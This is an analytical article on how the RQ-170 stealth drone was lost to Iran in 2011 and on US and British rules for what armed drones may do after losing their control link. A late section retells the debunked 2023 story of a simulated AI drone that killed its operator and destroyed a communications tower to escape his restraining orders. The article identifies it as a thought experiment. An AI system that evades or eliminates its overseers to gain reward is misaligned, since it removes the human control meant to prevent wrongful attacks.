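The RQ-170 is an unarmed flying-wing jet with a wingspan of about 20 metres. Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, which had also built the D-21, built the aircraft, and the Air Force flew it for the CIA and others. According to Government Executive's *Officials* (2011), planners routed each flight so that certain curves of the aircraft faced away from known enemy radars.

The dates in the public accounts don't quite match. Officials told Government Executive that they had lost contact with the drone on Tuesday 29 November. On Sunday 4 December, Iran announced that it had shot down an RQ-170 near its eastern border. AINonline's *Iran Claims Shootdown of Stealthy U.S. Drone* (2011) quotes the NATO force in Afghanistan as saying operators had lost control of an unarmed American drone over western Afghanistan "late last week".

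On 8 December, Iranian television showed the aircraft. The same day, a Pentagon spokesman said the United States had not recovered its missing drone, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Iran said it captured the RQ-170 at Kashmar, 140 miles inside the country. The NATO statement probably concealed the real mission, since American officials told the Associated Press that a fleet of stealth drones had spied on Iran for years.

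#### The Iranian engineer's account

The most detailed Iranian version appeared a week after the broadcast in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. The unnamed engineer said that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's communications to force it onto autopilot, then fed it false position data, including height, so that it landed at a spot in Iran that its computer identified as its home base in Afghanistan. He said they had not needed to break into the control link. He also said that the landing site and the base were at almost the same altitude, but that an error of a few metres had damaged the aircraft's underside.

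The account explains how Iran got the aircraft in such good condition. It also matches a boast from September 2011, when an Iranian general responsible for electronic warfare said that Iran could feed a guided missile false information and send it to a different destination.

There are good reasons to doubt the engineer's version. He belonged to a team studying the captured aircraft, so he may have known about the capture only second-hand, although he said "we". Iran had first claimed that it shot the drone down. The similar altitudes are weak evidence, because anyone could have found them on a map afterwards.

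#### The American account

American officials said that Iran had neither shot down nor hacked the drone, but they disagreed about what had gone wrong. Government Executive's sources suspected the navigation system. Others thought the drone had lost its link, run out of fuel and crashed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran*. Loren Thompson, a defence analyst at the Lexington Institute, said in the same article that the RQ-170 was supposed to return to base if it lost its link. Because it had not, he thought a software or mechanical failure was likely.

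In Fox News' *Iran Hijacked Spy Drone With GPS Hack?* (2011), a senior official calls the engineer's claim "ludicrous". But Government Executive noted that it was unclear how officials could know nobody had hacked the drone. Once the return link fails, a crew can't tell an aircraft with broken navigation from one that is following false signals. The drone's operators also had an obvious reason to prefer an accident as the explanation over an Iranian success.

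#### Circling until the fuel ran out

The drone may instead have followed its lost-link procedure. David Cenciotti, an Italian aviation journalist, wrote in The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) that an RQ-170 without a link circles until contact returns or its fuel runs out. He thought Iran had probably jammed the link, and that the drone circled until it came down. He also thought false GPS signals might have moved it while it circled, but his explanation doesn't depend on them.

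Cenciotti gives no source for this procedure, and it conflicts with Thompson's description of an automatic return. Both accounts could be partly right, since many lost-link plans combine circling with a flight home. The plan stored in the aircraft has never become public.

This explanation doesn't require jamming either. Stephen Trimble, an analyst at the aviation publication Flight Global, believed that Iran owned a Russian electronic warfare system that could have attacked the link. But he also told Fox News that the drone could have malfunctioned and run out of fuel without Iranian interference.

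### Testing the explanations

The table compares the three explanations with the main evidence.

| Evidence | Iran guided it to a landing | It malfunctioned | It circled until its fuel ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly intact airframe | Fits well | Fits if it came down gently | Fits if it glided or fell flat |
| Damage to the underside | Fits a rough landing | Fits a crash landing | Fits a crash landing |
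| Navigation mainly inertial | Counts against it | Little effect | Little effect |
| Doubt that it would land itself | Counts against it | Little effect | Fits |
| Landing site 140 miles inside Iran | Fits | Fits | Fits if it was already over Iran |

#### The airframe

The condition of the aircraft is the best evidence for the engineer's account. One senior American military official considered how a drone could have fallen from such a height and remained almost intact to be a major question. Dan Goure, also of the Lexington Institute, argued that the drone's condition ruled out an engine or navigation failure and left either an electronic attack or a fault in the command system.

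That goes too far, because an aircraft without engine power can still glide. If the RQ-170 was at 50,000 feet and could glide 15 feet forward for every foot it lost, it could have covered about 120 nautical miles before reaching the ground. With empty tanks, it would also have been less likely to burn. The Iran Times reported that the aviation analyst Bill Sweetman told CNN the aircraft could have stayed largely intact if it had come down in a flat spin.

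The drone may also have been in worse condition than it appeared. Analysts who studied the video thought one wing might have broken off and that Iran had quickly repaired it. Some American officials said the aircraft had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled it and painted over the damage.

The underside might have shown how the drone came down, but the Iranians covered it with banners. Brookings' *What Does the Downed U.S. Drone in Iran Mean for U.S. Security* notes that this made it impossible to tell what was damaged or how badly. The landing gear would have been especially useful evidence, because an aircraft that lands automatically should lower its wheels first, while one that ran out of fuel while circling would probably still have had them up.

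#### Navigation

An unnamed American analyst said at the time that GPS was not the RQ-170's primary navigation sensor. The aircraft steered by an inertial system, and GPS only corrected that system's drift. If so, jamming GPS would have made the drone's navigation slightly less accurate but would not have stopped it from flying home.

This doesn't rule out false signals, which can corrupt a combined system, but the size of the error makes the engineer's story hard to believe. Kashmar is about 430 nautical miles from Kandahar, which Air & Space Magazine's *The Drone that Stalked Bin Laden* gives as the drone's home runway. For the drone to land at Kashmar as if it were Kandahar, its computed position would have to be off by that whole distance. An inertial system that drifted one nautical mile an hour would have revealed such a large error, unless the computer always gave priority to GPS.

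Building up an error of 430 nautical miles gradually would have taken more than four hours, even if the false position moved away from the true one at 100 knots. The Iranians would also have had to keep their signals on the aircraft throughout.

The Iranians would also have had to follow a stealth drone closely enough to control it. A specialist quoted by the Iran Times said that Iran's air defences could not detect an aircraft like the RQ-170. But Government Executive points out that if the drone had a fault, radar could have detected it more easily as it glided lower. Cenciotti suggests that the Iranians might have learned its regular routes.

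#### The landing

In The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011), Cenciotti objects that matching altitudes are not enough for a safe automatic landing. The false runway would also have to face the same way as the real one, with no obstacles on it or on the approach. He doubts that the drone would have tried to land at all, because a local crew normally lands such aircraft over a line-of-sight link.

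The doubt is reasonable but not conclusive. The Global Hawk that lost contact with its crew in 2021 flew a preprogrammed route home and began a landing approach, so some large American drones can do this, and the RQ-170 may have been able to as well. Even if it could, the engineer's account requires that the drone accepted a false position, had a suitable place to land and was programmed to land automatically after losing its link. No public evidence confirms any of these conditions.

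#### The location and the delay

If the drone had lost its link over western Afghanistan and circled there, it would not have come down 140 miles inside Iran unless the wind, a navigation fault or false signals had taken it far off course. The circling explanation fits the landing site better if the drone was already spying on Iran, because it could then have circled near the place where the link failed.

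US analysts argued that the Iranians took days to find the aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Iranian Account Of RQ-170 Loss Challenges Physics*. If the Iranians had guided it to a landing, they should have been waiting for it. The five days between the reported loss of contact and Iran's announcement are consistent with a search, but Iran might also have found the drone immediately and waited to announce it.

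#### What is established

The United States lost contact with an RQ-170, and Iran recovered it largely intact. President Obama effectively confirmed this by saying that his government had asked for it back. There is no public proof that Iran jammed the link or sent false signals, or that the aircraft followed its lost-link plan. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) says the incident underscored fears about spoofing but did not prove them.

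The guided landing is the least likely explanation because so many things would have had to go right for Iran. It is more plausible that the drone had an onboard failure or ran out of fuel after a long wait, and both may have happened, one after the other. Iran could have caused the loss by jamming the link even if it had no control over where the aircraft came down.

### Why the aircraft did not destroy itself

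Government Executive reports that American officials had hoped the drone would destroy itself. No published account explains why it didn't. Popular Science had reported in 2009 that American drones did not carry destruct systems, so the RQ-170 may not have had one. If it did, the fault that ended the flight might also have disabled the system, or the system might have needed a command that could not arrive over a dead link.

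A secret aircraft is a strong candidate for self-destruction under the earlier break-even calculation, but the operators would have had to accept the risk of an accident on every flight, including over their own base.

The method of ending the flight would also have mattered. Cutting the engine, a common method, might have let the aircraft glide down in good condition, much as if it had run out of fuel. To keep it from Iran, planners would have needed a forced dive or an explosive charge. A forced dive would have required working flight controls, and even a charge could have left pieces worth studying, as happened with the D-21.

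The drone had some protection for its secrets. According to Government Executive, several of its software packages would corrupt themselves if its communications equipment did not receive the proper signals at certain points. This is also a default behaviour, but it does much less damage than destroying the aircraft, because technicians can reload the software if the drone comes home. Planners can therefore set this to happen after a shorter outage, provided the aircraft can fly without that software. It does not protect the airframe or sensors, and officials did not know which packages were still intact.

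They worried more about the software than the stealth technology. If China helped Iran read the software and work out how the encryption functioned, other American intelligence systems might be at risk, even after the United States had changed its codes.

### The plans to recover or bomb the wreck

The aircraft did not self-destruct, so the United States considered recovering or destroying it. In Fox News' *U.S. Weighed Options to Recover, Destroy Drone in Iran*, a senior official confirmed three options: sending a special operations team to retrieve it, sending a team to blow it up, or destroying it from the air. Fox News' *U.S. Considered Sending Commandos to Get Drone Downed in Iran*, summarizing a December 2011 Wall Street Journal report, says officials also considered using allied agents inside Iran.

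The sources give different reasons for abandoning these plans. An official told The Wall Street Journal that nobody favoured them because they could have caused a larger incident, and that Iran could have called a raid an act of war. Government Executive says Iranian troops found the wreck before the United States could act. Both could be true, since the political risk would have grown once soldiers were guarding the site.

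It is also unclear how quickly the United States could have struck. The Wall Street Journal's source said officials knew immediately that the drone had come down in eastern Iran. Government Executive reports that the military diverted other intelligence assets, possibly including a satellite, to look for it. Officials may have known the general area but not a position precise enough to bomb.

Former vice-president Dick Cheney later said that Obama should have ordered an airstrike as soon as the drone went down. A strike would have denied Iran most of the aircraft, but it meant bombing a country the United States was not at war with to protect a drone that had been spying on it. American forces did not have this problem when they destroyed the Reaper that made a forced landing in 2025.

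### Iran's copies

Iran complained to the UN Security Council on 9 December that the drone had violated its airspace. Three days later, Obama confirmed that the United States had asked for the drone back. Iran refused, and its defence minister said that Washington should have apologised instead.

In April 2012, Iranian commanders said they had extracted all the drone's data and were building a copy. That December, Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh said that Iran knew "each and every step" the aircraft had taken and that it had not been spying on nuclear sites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran Claims RQ-170 Secrets Cracked*. In February 2013, Iran released video that it said came from the drone and showed a landing at Kandahar. The video, if genuine, showed that Iran had read at least some of the stored data, but didn't prove that Iran had decoded all of it.

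Iran displayed its first copy of the RQ-170 in May 2014, but people familiar with the original design said it was a mock-up that could not fly. Iran claimed a successful test flight that November. In 2016, it presented a full-sized version called the Simorgh and a smaller one called the Saegheh, which an Iranian news agency said could carry four precision-guided bombs.

In February 2018, Israel shot down a Saegheh during a clash involving Iranian forces in Syria, confirming that at least one of these designs could fly. Israeli media reported that the drone's design was largely based on the RQ-170. Brigadier General Tomer Bar of the Israeli Air Force called the drone quite advanced and said that it emulated Western technology.

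The Saegheh's resemblance to the RQ-170 shows that Iran could reproduce the shape, but not that it had copied the sensors, software or stealth coating. Iranian engineers could have worked out much of the shape from photographs, though having the aircraft must have saved them time. The Saegheh also failed to evade Israel's air defences.

The United States kept using the RQ-170 after Iran captured one. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta said in December 2011 that drone flights over Iran would "absolutely" continue. The Air Force still had an estimated 20 to 30 RQ-170s in 2021, and at least one took part in the American intervention in Venezuela in January 2026.

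## What an armed drone may do without its operator

The RQ-170 that Iran captured was unarmed. For an armed drone, planners must decide in advance where it will fly if it loses its link and whether it may still attack. The lost-link plans stored on a Predator or Reaper cover only the flight. Newer drones and munitions can find and follow targets with their own software, so their designers could let them attack without a link.

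### Why a Reaper brings its missiles home

Before a Reaper crew fires a Hellfire missile, the sensor operator finds the target with the camera and the crew confirms that it has permission to attack. The sensor operator then points a laser at the target, and the pilot releases the missile, which homes in on the reflected light. The crew needs a working link to see the picture and send the commands.

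If the link fails before the weapon is released, nobody can complete the firing sequence. The emergency mission contains a route for the autopilot to fly but does not allow it to choose a target or release a weapon, so the aircraft returns with its missiles on board. No published account of the armed Predators that vanished, or of the armed Reaper that headed for Tajikistan in 2009, describes a drone firing after it lost its link.

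Holding fire is a much easier default to choose than a route. Every route uses fuel and may lead into bad weather or another country, but a drone can always refrain from attacking. Holding fire usually means only losing a chance to hit a target, though it may endanger troops who were counting on the drone. The missiles are still dangerous if the aircraft crashes, which is another reason to send it home over uninhabited land.

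### The American rule on lost communications

The main American rules on weapons that can act by themselves are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), included a rule for "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, when they were carried on unmanned aircraft or vehicles. It barred these weapons, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", from selecting and attacking any target that an authorised human operator had not already selected.

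The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 directive, omits that clause and has no equivalent sentence about lost communications. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, comments on the new text paragraph by paragraph in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) but doesn't mention the omission. He explains that he flagged only the most significant changes, so he may have considered this one minor.

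The definitions still distinguish between old and new targets. A semi-autonomous weapon is one that its designers intend to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The 2023 text also defines such a group for the first time. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a general class of targets, or every tank of a certain model, does not.

A drone that picked new targets after losing its link would therefore have an autonomous mode. In most cases, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The 2012 directive had a similar approval process, so even the old clause was not an absolute ban.

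| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Specific rule for lost communications | Yes, for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms | No |
| Finishing an attack on a selected target | Allowed | Allowed |
| Selecting a new target to destroy | Generally needs senior approval | Generally needs senior approval |
| Required limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
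| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as required | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |

The omission matters most for unintended behaviour. The old clause specified what the weapon must not do when communications failed, whereas the new definition depends on what its designers intend it to do. If a software fault made a drone choose its own target after a lost link, its designers could truthfully say that they had never meant it to work that way. They would still have to meet the directive's general requirement to minimise failures, including those caused by jamming and degraded communications, but that requirement is harder to test than a specific rule.

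Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the directive for replacing "ensure" with "sufficient confidence" and removing several references to "control". A Pentagon official told the group that the department had removed "control" for technical accuracy, because people disagreed about how it differed from "judgment". The complaint about control is only partly convincing, since the new text still requires protection against interference by unauthorised people. Human Rights Watch also points out that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has taken an active part in armed drone operations.

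The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a recent law requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver. The primer also states that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

#### The revision due in 2026

The rule may change again soon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also puts the deadline in early September. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the January 2023 version is the latest available.

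The memorandum's aims don't settle what an armed drone may do after losing its link. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises them as keeping autonomous weapons within the chain of command and holding commanders personally accountable. A drone without a link can't receive new orders, so it can respect the chain of command only by following limits that its commanders set earlier. Congress may add its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee approved some, but committee approval alone does not make them law.

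### Two test cases

The following hypothetical cases show how the distinction between selected and new targets would work in practice.

#### Case A: a missile already committed to a target

An operator selects a military truck and fires a missile that can home in on it without further help. The missile will take 25 seconds to arrive, but the link fails ten seconds after launch.

Both versions of the directive allow the missile to continue, because a person selected the truck before the link failed. Stopping the attack might not be safer, because the missile would still come down somewhere unless it could destroy itself.

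With the link down, the crew can no longer divert the missile. Normally, if a bus pulled up beside the truck during the last 15 seconds, a crew guiding a missile by laser could move the laser away and send the missile into empty ground. The directive requires a person to have chosen the target but doesn't require anyone to confirm, just before impact, that the choice is still right.

The missile could also lose track of the truck and lock onto a similar one nearby. That would be a new target, even if the missile's software registered it as the old one. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon addresses this risk partly through tactics. Crews should fire in a way that maximizes the chance that the missile's sensor will find only the selected target when it switches on.

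#### Case B: a drone still searching

A drone is looking for tanks in a square of countryside 10 kilometres across. The operator has approved the search area and the type of tank but has not selected a particular vehicle. The link fails, and two minutes later the drone's software finds a match.

A semi-autonomous drone that has lost its link may not attack a tank if its operator had chosen only the model of tank and the area. That doesn't count as selecting a target, because the definition excludes a general class or type. The drone may record the tank's position, keep watching it or fly home.

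A drone that senior officials have approved as an autonomous weapon may attack without a link, but the 2023 directive requires it to finish the attack within a period and an area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator, and without a link it can only end the attack.

The area limit, like any geographic limit, fails if false navigation signals shift the drone's computed position. The drone could then search a town outside the approved square without recording a violation, so a careful planner would also set a short time limit.

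#### Between the two cases

Suppose instead that the operator has selected a column of six tanks before the link fails. Ten minutes later, the drone finds four tanks of the same model 5 kilometres further along the road. The drone may attack them if they are part of the same column, but they could belong to another unit that nobody has selected.

After losing its link, the drone has to determine from its own sensor data whether the tanks it sees are the ones its operator selected. An unbroken track from the moment of selection would be good evidence. If the tanks disappeared into a wood for several minutes, the drone would have to identify them again, which is close to choosing a new target. A strict lost-link setting would cancel the authority to attack whenever the drone lost track of its target, even briefly. This would prevent some legitimate attacks in order to avoid a mistake that no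 one could correct.

### Weapons that rely on a distant supervisor

Some autonomous weapons, such as automatic guns and missiles that defend a base against incoming rockets, do not need the senior review because an operator watches them and can stop them. Scharre notes that under the 2012 directive these weapons had to be in the same place as people, who could shut them down by hand if they malfunctioned. The 2023 version dropped that condition, so a supervised weapon may defend a base from somewhere else, or defend a drone or an unmanned ship.

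A lost link is more serious for these weapons because the exemption depends on an operator who can end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, and a remote operator can do that only over a working link. The 2023 directive doesn't specify what the weapon should do if the link fails while it is defending something. It could stop firing, which would leave the base or drone exposed, or it could continue without the supervision that justified the exemption. Designers who want to stay within the exemption should have the weapon stop firing, or at least limit it to objects already heading straight for whatever it protects.

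Just Security reports that some other weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous in service. If a crew procedure is all that prevents such a weapon from choosing targets, that protection ends when the link is lost, because the crew can no longer carry out the procedure. The restriction therefore has to be set in the weapon's own software before launch, with the more permissive mode switched off.

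### British policy

Britain has published no rule as specific as the 2012 clause. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy paper, required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person could meet this requirement by supervising the weapon as it operates or by setting its limits beforehand.

Limits set beforehand still apply after the link fails and supervision ends. British policy could therefore permit the searching drone in Case B to attack if officials judged the limits on area, time and target type tight enough for the context. The American definition is clearer about that drone, treating it as autonomous because its operator chose only a type of target. In practice the two policies may lead to similar decisions, since American officials can also approve an autonomous weapon, and both governments leave officials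 to judge how much human involvement is enough.

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty stricter than either. It would prohibit weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and all autonomous weapons that target people. It would probably rule out the attack in Case B, though that would depend largely on whether limits set before launch counted as control.

### Loitering munitions

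A loitering munition is a small drone with a built-in warhead that circles until its operator finds something to attack, then dives into it. The American Switchblade 600, made by AeroVironment, can stay in the air for about 40 minutes. Its "wave-off" feature, as AeroVironment calls it, lets the operator call off an attack during the dive, send the munition back to circling and commit it again to the same target or a different one.

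The wave-off is an abort command, so it needs a working link. If a munition can follow a selected target with its own sensor, its designers could let it finish the dive after the link fails. This would correspond to Case A and fit the rule in the 2012 directive. Jamming the link during the dive would then not save the target, and might prevent the operator from calling off a mistaken attack.

A munition that loses its link before anyone has selected a target is harder to plan for. It can fly home like a Reaper only if it has a way to land, and its crew would then have to approach a live warhead. Planners could have it wait for the link to return and, if it doesn't, dive into a chosen patch of empty ground or destroy itself in the air. AeroVironment's public descriptions cover the wave-off but do not appear to include the Switchblade's setting for this situation.

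How long a munition can wait depends on its remaining endurance and its distance from the disposal point. The operator may therefore need to change that point during the flight, as a Predator pilot revises an emergency mission.

### Collaborative combat aircraft

The US Air Force is developing jet-powered drones, called collaborative combat aircraft, to fly with crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. Both use software that can carry out tasks as well as follow waypoints. The Air Force keeps the mission software separate from the software that flies the aircraft so that it can change one without replacing the other.

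Air Force officials have said that a person will decide whether these aircraft use lethal force. But the Air Force does not appear to have published the lost-link procedure for either aircraft, including how long it waits when it can't reach that person, whether another fighter can take over, and what happens to an attack already under way.

The directive gives some idea of what the Air Force could allow an armed drone to do after it loses its link. The table applies the 2023 text to five possible actions, none of which is a confirmed setting.

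| Possible action after a lost link | How the directive would treat it |
|---|---|
| Fly home or rejoin the formation | No decision to use force |
| Jam an enemy radar | Exempt from senior review if it is non-lethal and aimed only at equipment |
| Finish an attack on an aircraft the pilot selected | Semi-autonomous, so exempt from senior review |
| Shoot down a missile coming towards it | Exempt only if an operator is supervising |
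| Attack an aircraft it has just found | Autonomous, so it needs senior approval |

Separate software could help the Air Force enforce these differences. After a lost link, the flight software could keep full authority to avoid other aircraft, save fuel and choose a way home, while a simpler program blocked the release of weapons. Engineers could test the simpler program thoroughly even if they couldn't predict every manoeuvre the drone might make. The two programs would have to run on separate hardware, or one fault could disable both.

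Testing the flight itself will be harder than it was for the Predator. A planner can check a list of waypoints on a map, but software that chooses its own route may respond differently each time. The directive requires tests for unexpected behaviour, and more tests when the software changes. Testers would need to cut the link in different phases of flight and also during an attack, because what the aircraft is allowed to do may change once a pilot selects a target.

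### The drone that supposedly attacked its own operator

In 2023 a story spread that an AI-controlled drone had turned on its operator in a US Air Force simulation. It came from a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led the service's AI test and operations work, gave in May at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, so it killed its operator, who sometimes told it not to attack. When its trainers penalised it for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

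No such simulation took place. Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The Air Force also denied running one. The story is not evidence of how any drone, real or simulated, has behaved.

Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible, and the scenario illustrates a possible design mistake. Software that is rewarded for destroying targets could earn more reward by losing its link if it may attack more freely without one. Designers can remove that incentive by giving the drone no more authority to use weapons after a lost link than it had before. This limit is also sensible for drones that don't learn from rewards, because a fault such as a loose cable should never expand a drone's authority to attack.

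### Does jamming make onboard authority necessary?

Supporters of letting weapons act alone expect links to fail in a major war. If every drone stopped attacking when it lost its link, an enemy could protect its forces with jammers. The Congressional Research Service says autonomous weapons could operate where damaged or blocked communications would stop other systems. War on the Rocks calls them "increasingly critical" in the Indo-Pacific, where American forces may have to fight without reliable communications.

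The same article argues that people exercise judgment when they authorise an attack, before launch. It notes that even existing conventional weapons do not have continuous human oversight. This is true of many missiles, and it is a fair objection to any rule requiring a working link until impact.

But as with long-range attack drones, losing the chance to correct an attack matters more the longer the drone flies after the link fails, because the crew's last information gets older. A truck moving at 60 km/h can travel 250 metres in the 15 seconds after the link fails in Case A, and 30 kilometres in half an hour.

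A simple calculation shows how much the target matters. Let *r* be the chance in any one minute that something happens to make the attack wrong. If that chance stays constant, then after *t* minutes:

chance that the attack has become wrong = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

Suppose *r* is 2% per minute for a vehicle on a busy road. The chance is then 18% after 10 minutes and 45% after 30. A commander who accepts at most 5% should let the authority to attack expire after about two and a half minutes. For a radar in an empty area, *r* might be 0.01% per minute, and the same 5% limit would allow about eight and a half hours.

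These figures are invented, and real risks don't arrive at a steady rate. A ceasefire would make every remaining attack wrong at once. Still, the example suggests that the strength of the argument from jamming depends on the target. Jamming is a good reason to let a weapon finish an attack on a radar that a person has selected, but a much weaker reason to let a drone hunt for vehicles on a road.

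The military benefit of the wider authority is also uncertain. Jamming that cuts the command link may come with false navigation signals, decoys and smoke, which make it harder for the drone to identify targets by itself. An enemy who knew that a drone would attack anything resembling a tank could lure it towards wrecks or vehicles from the drone's own side, a trick that a crew with a working link might notice.

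The 2023 directive leaves this trade-off to the officials who review each weapon. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, and adds that this does not mean never attacking. The public can't easily judge how officials apply that standard. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, and an official declined in 2023 to discuss individual systems.
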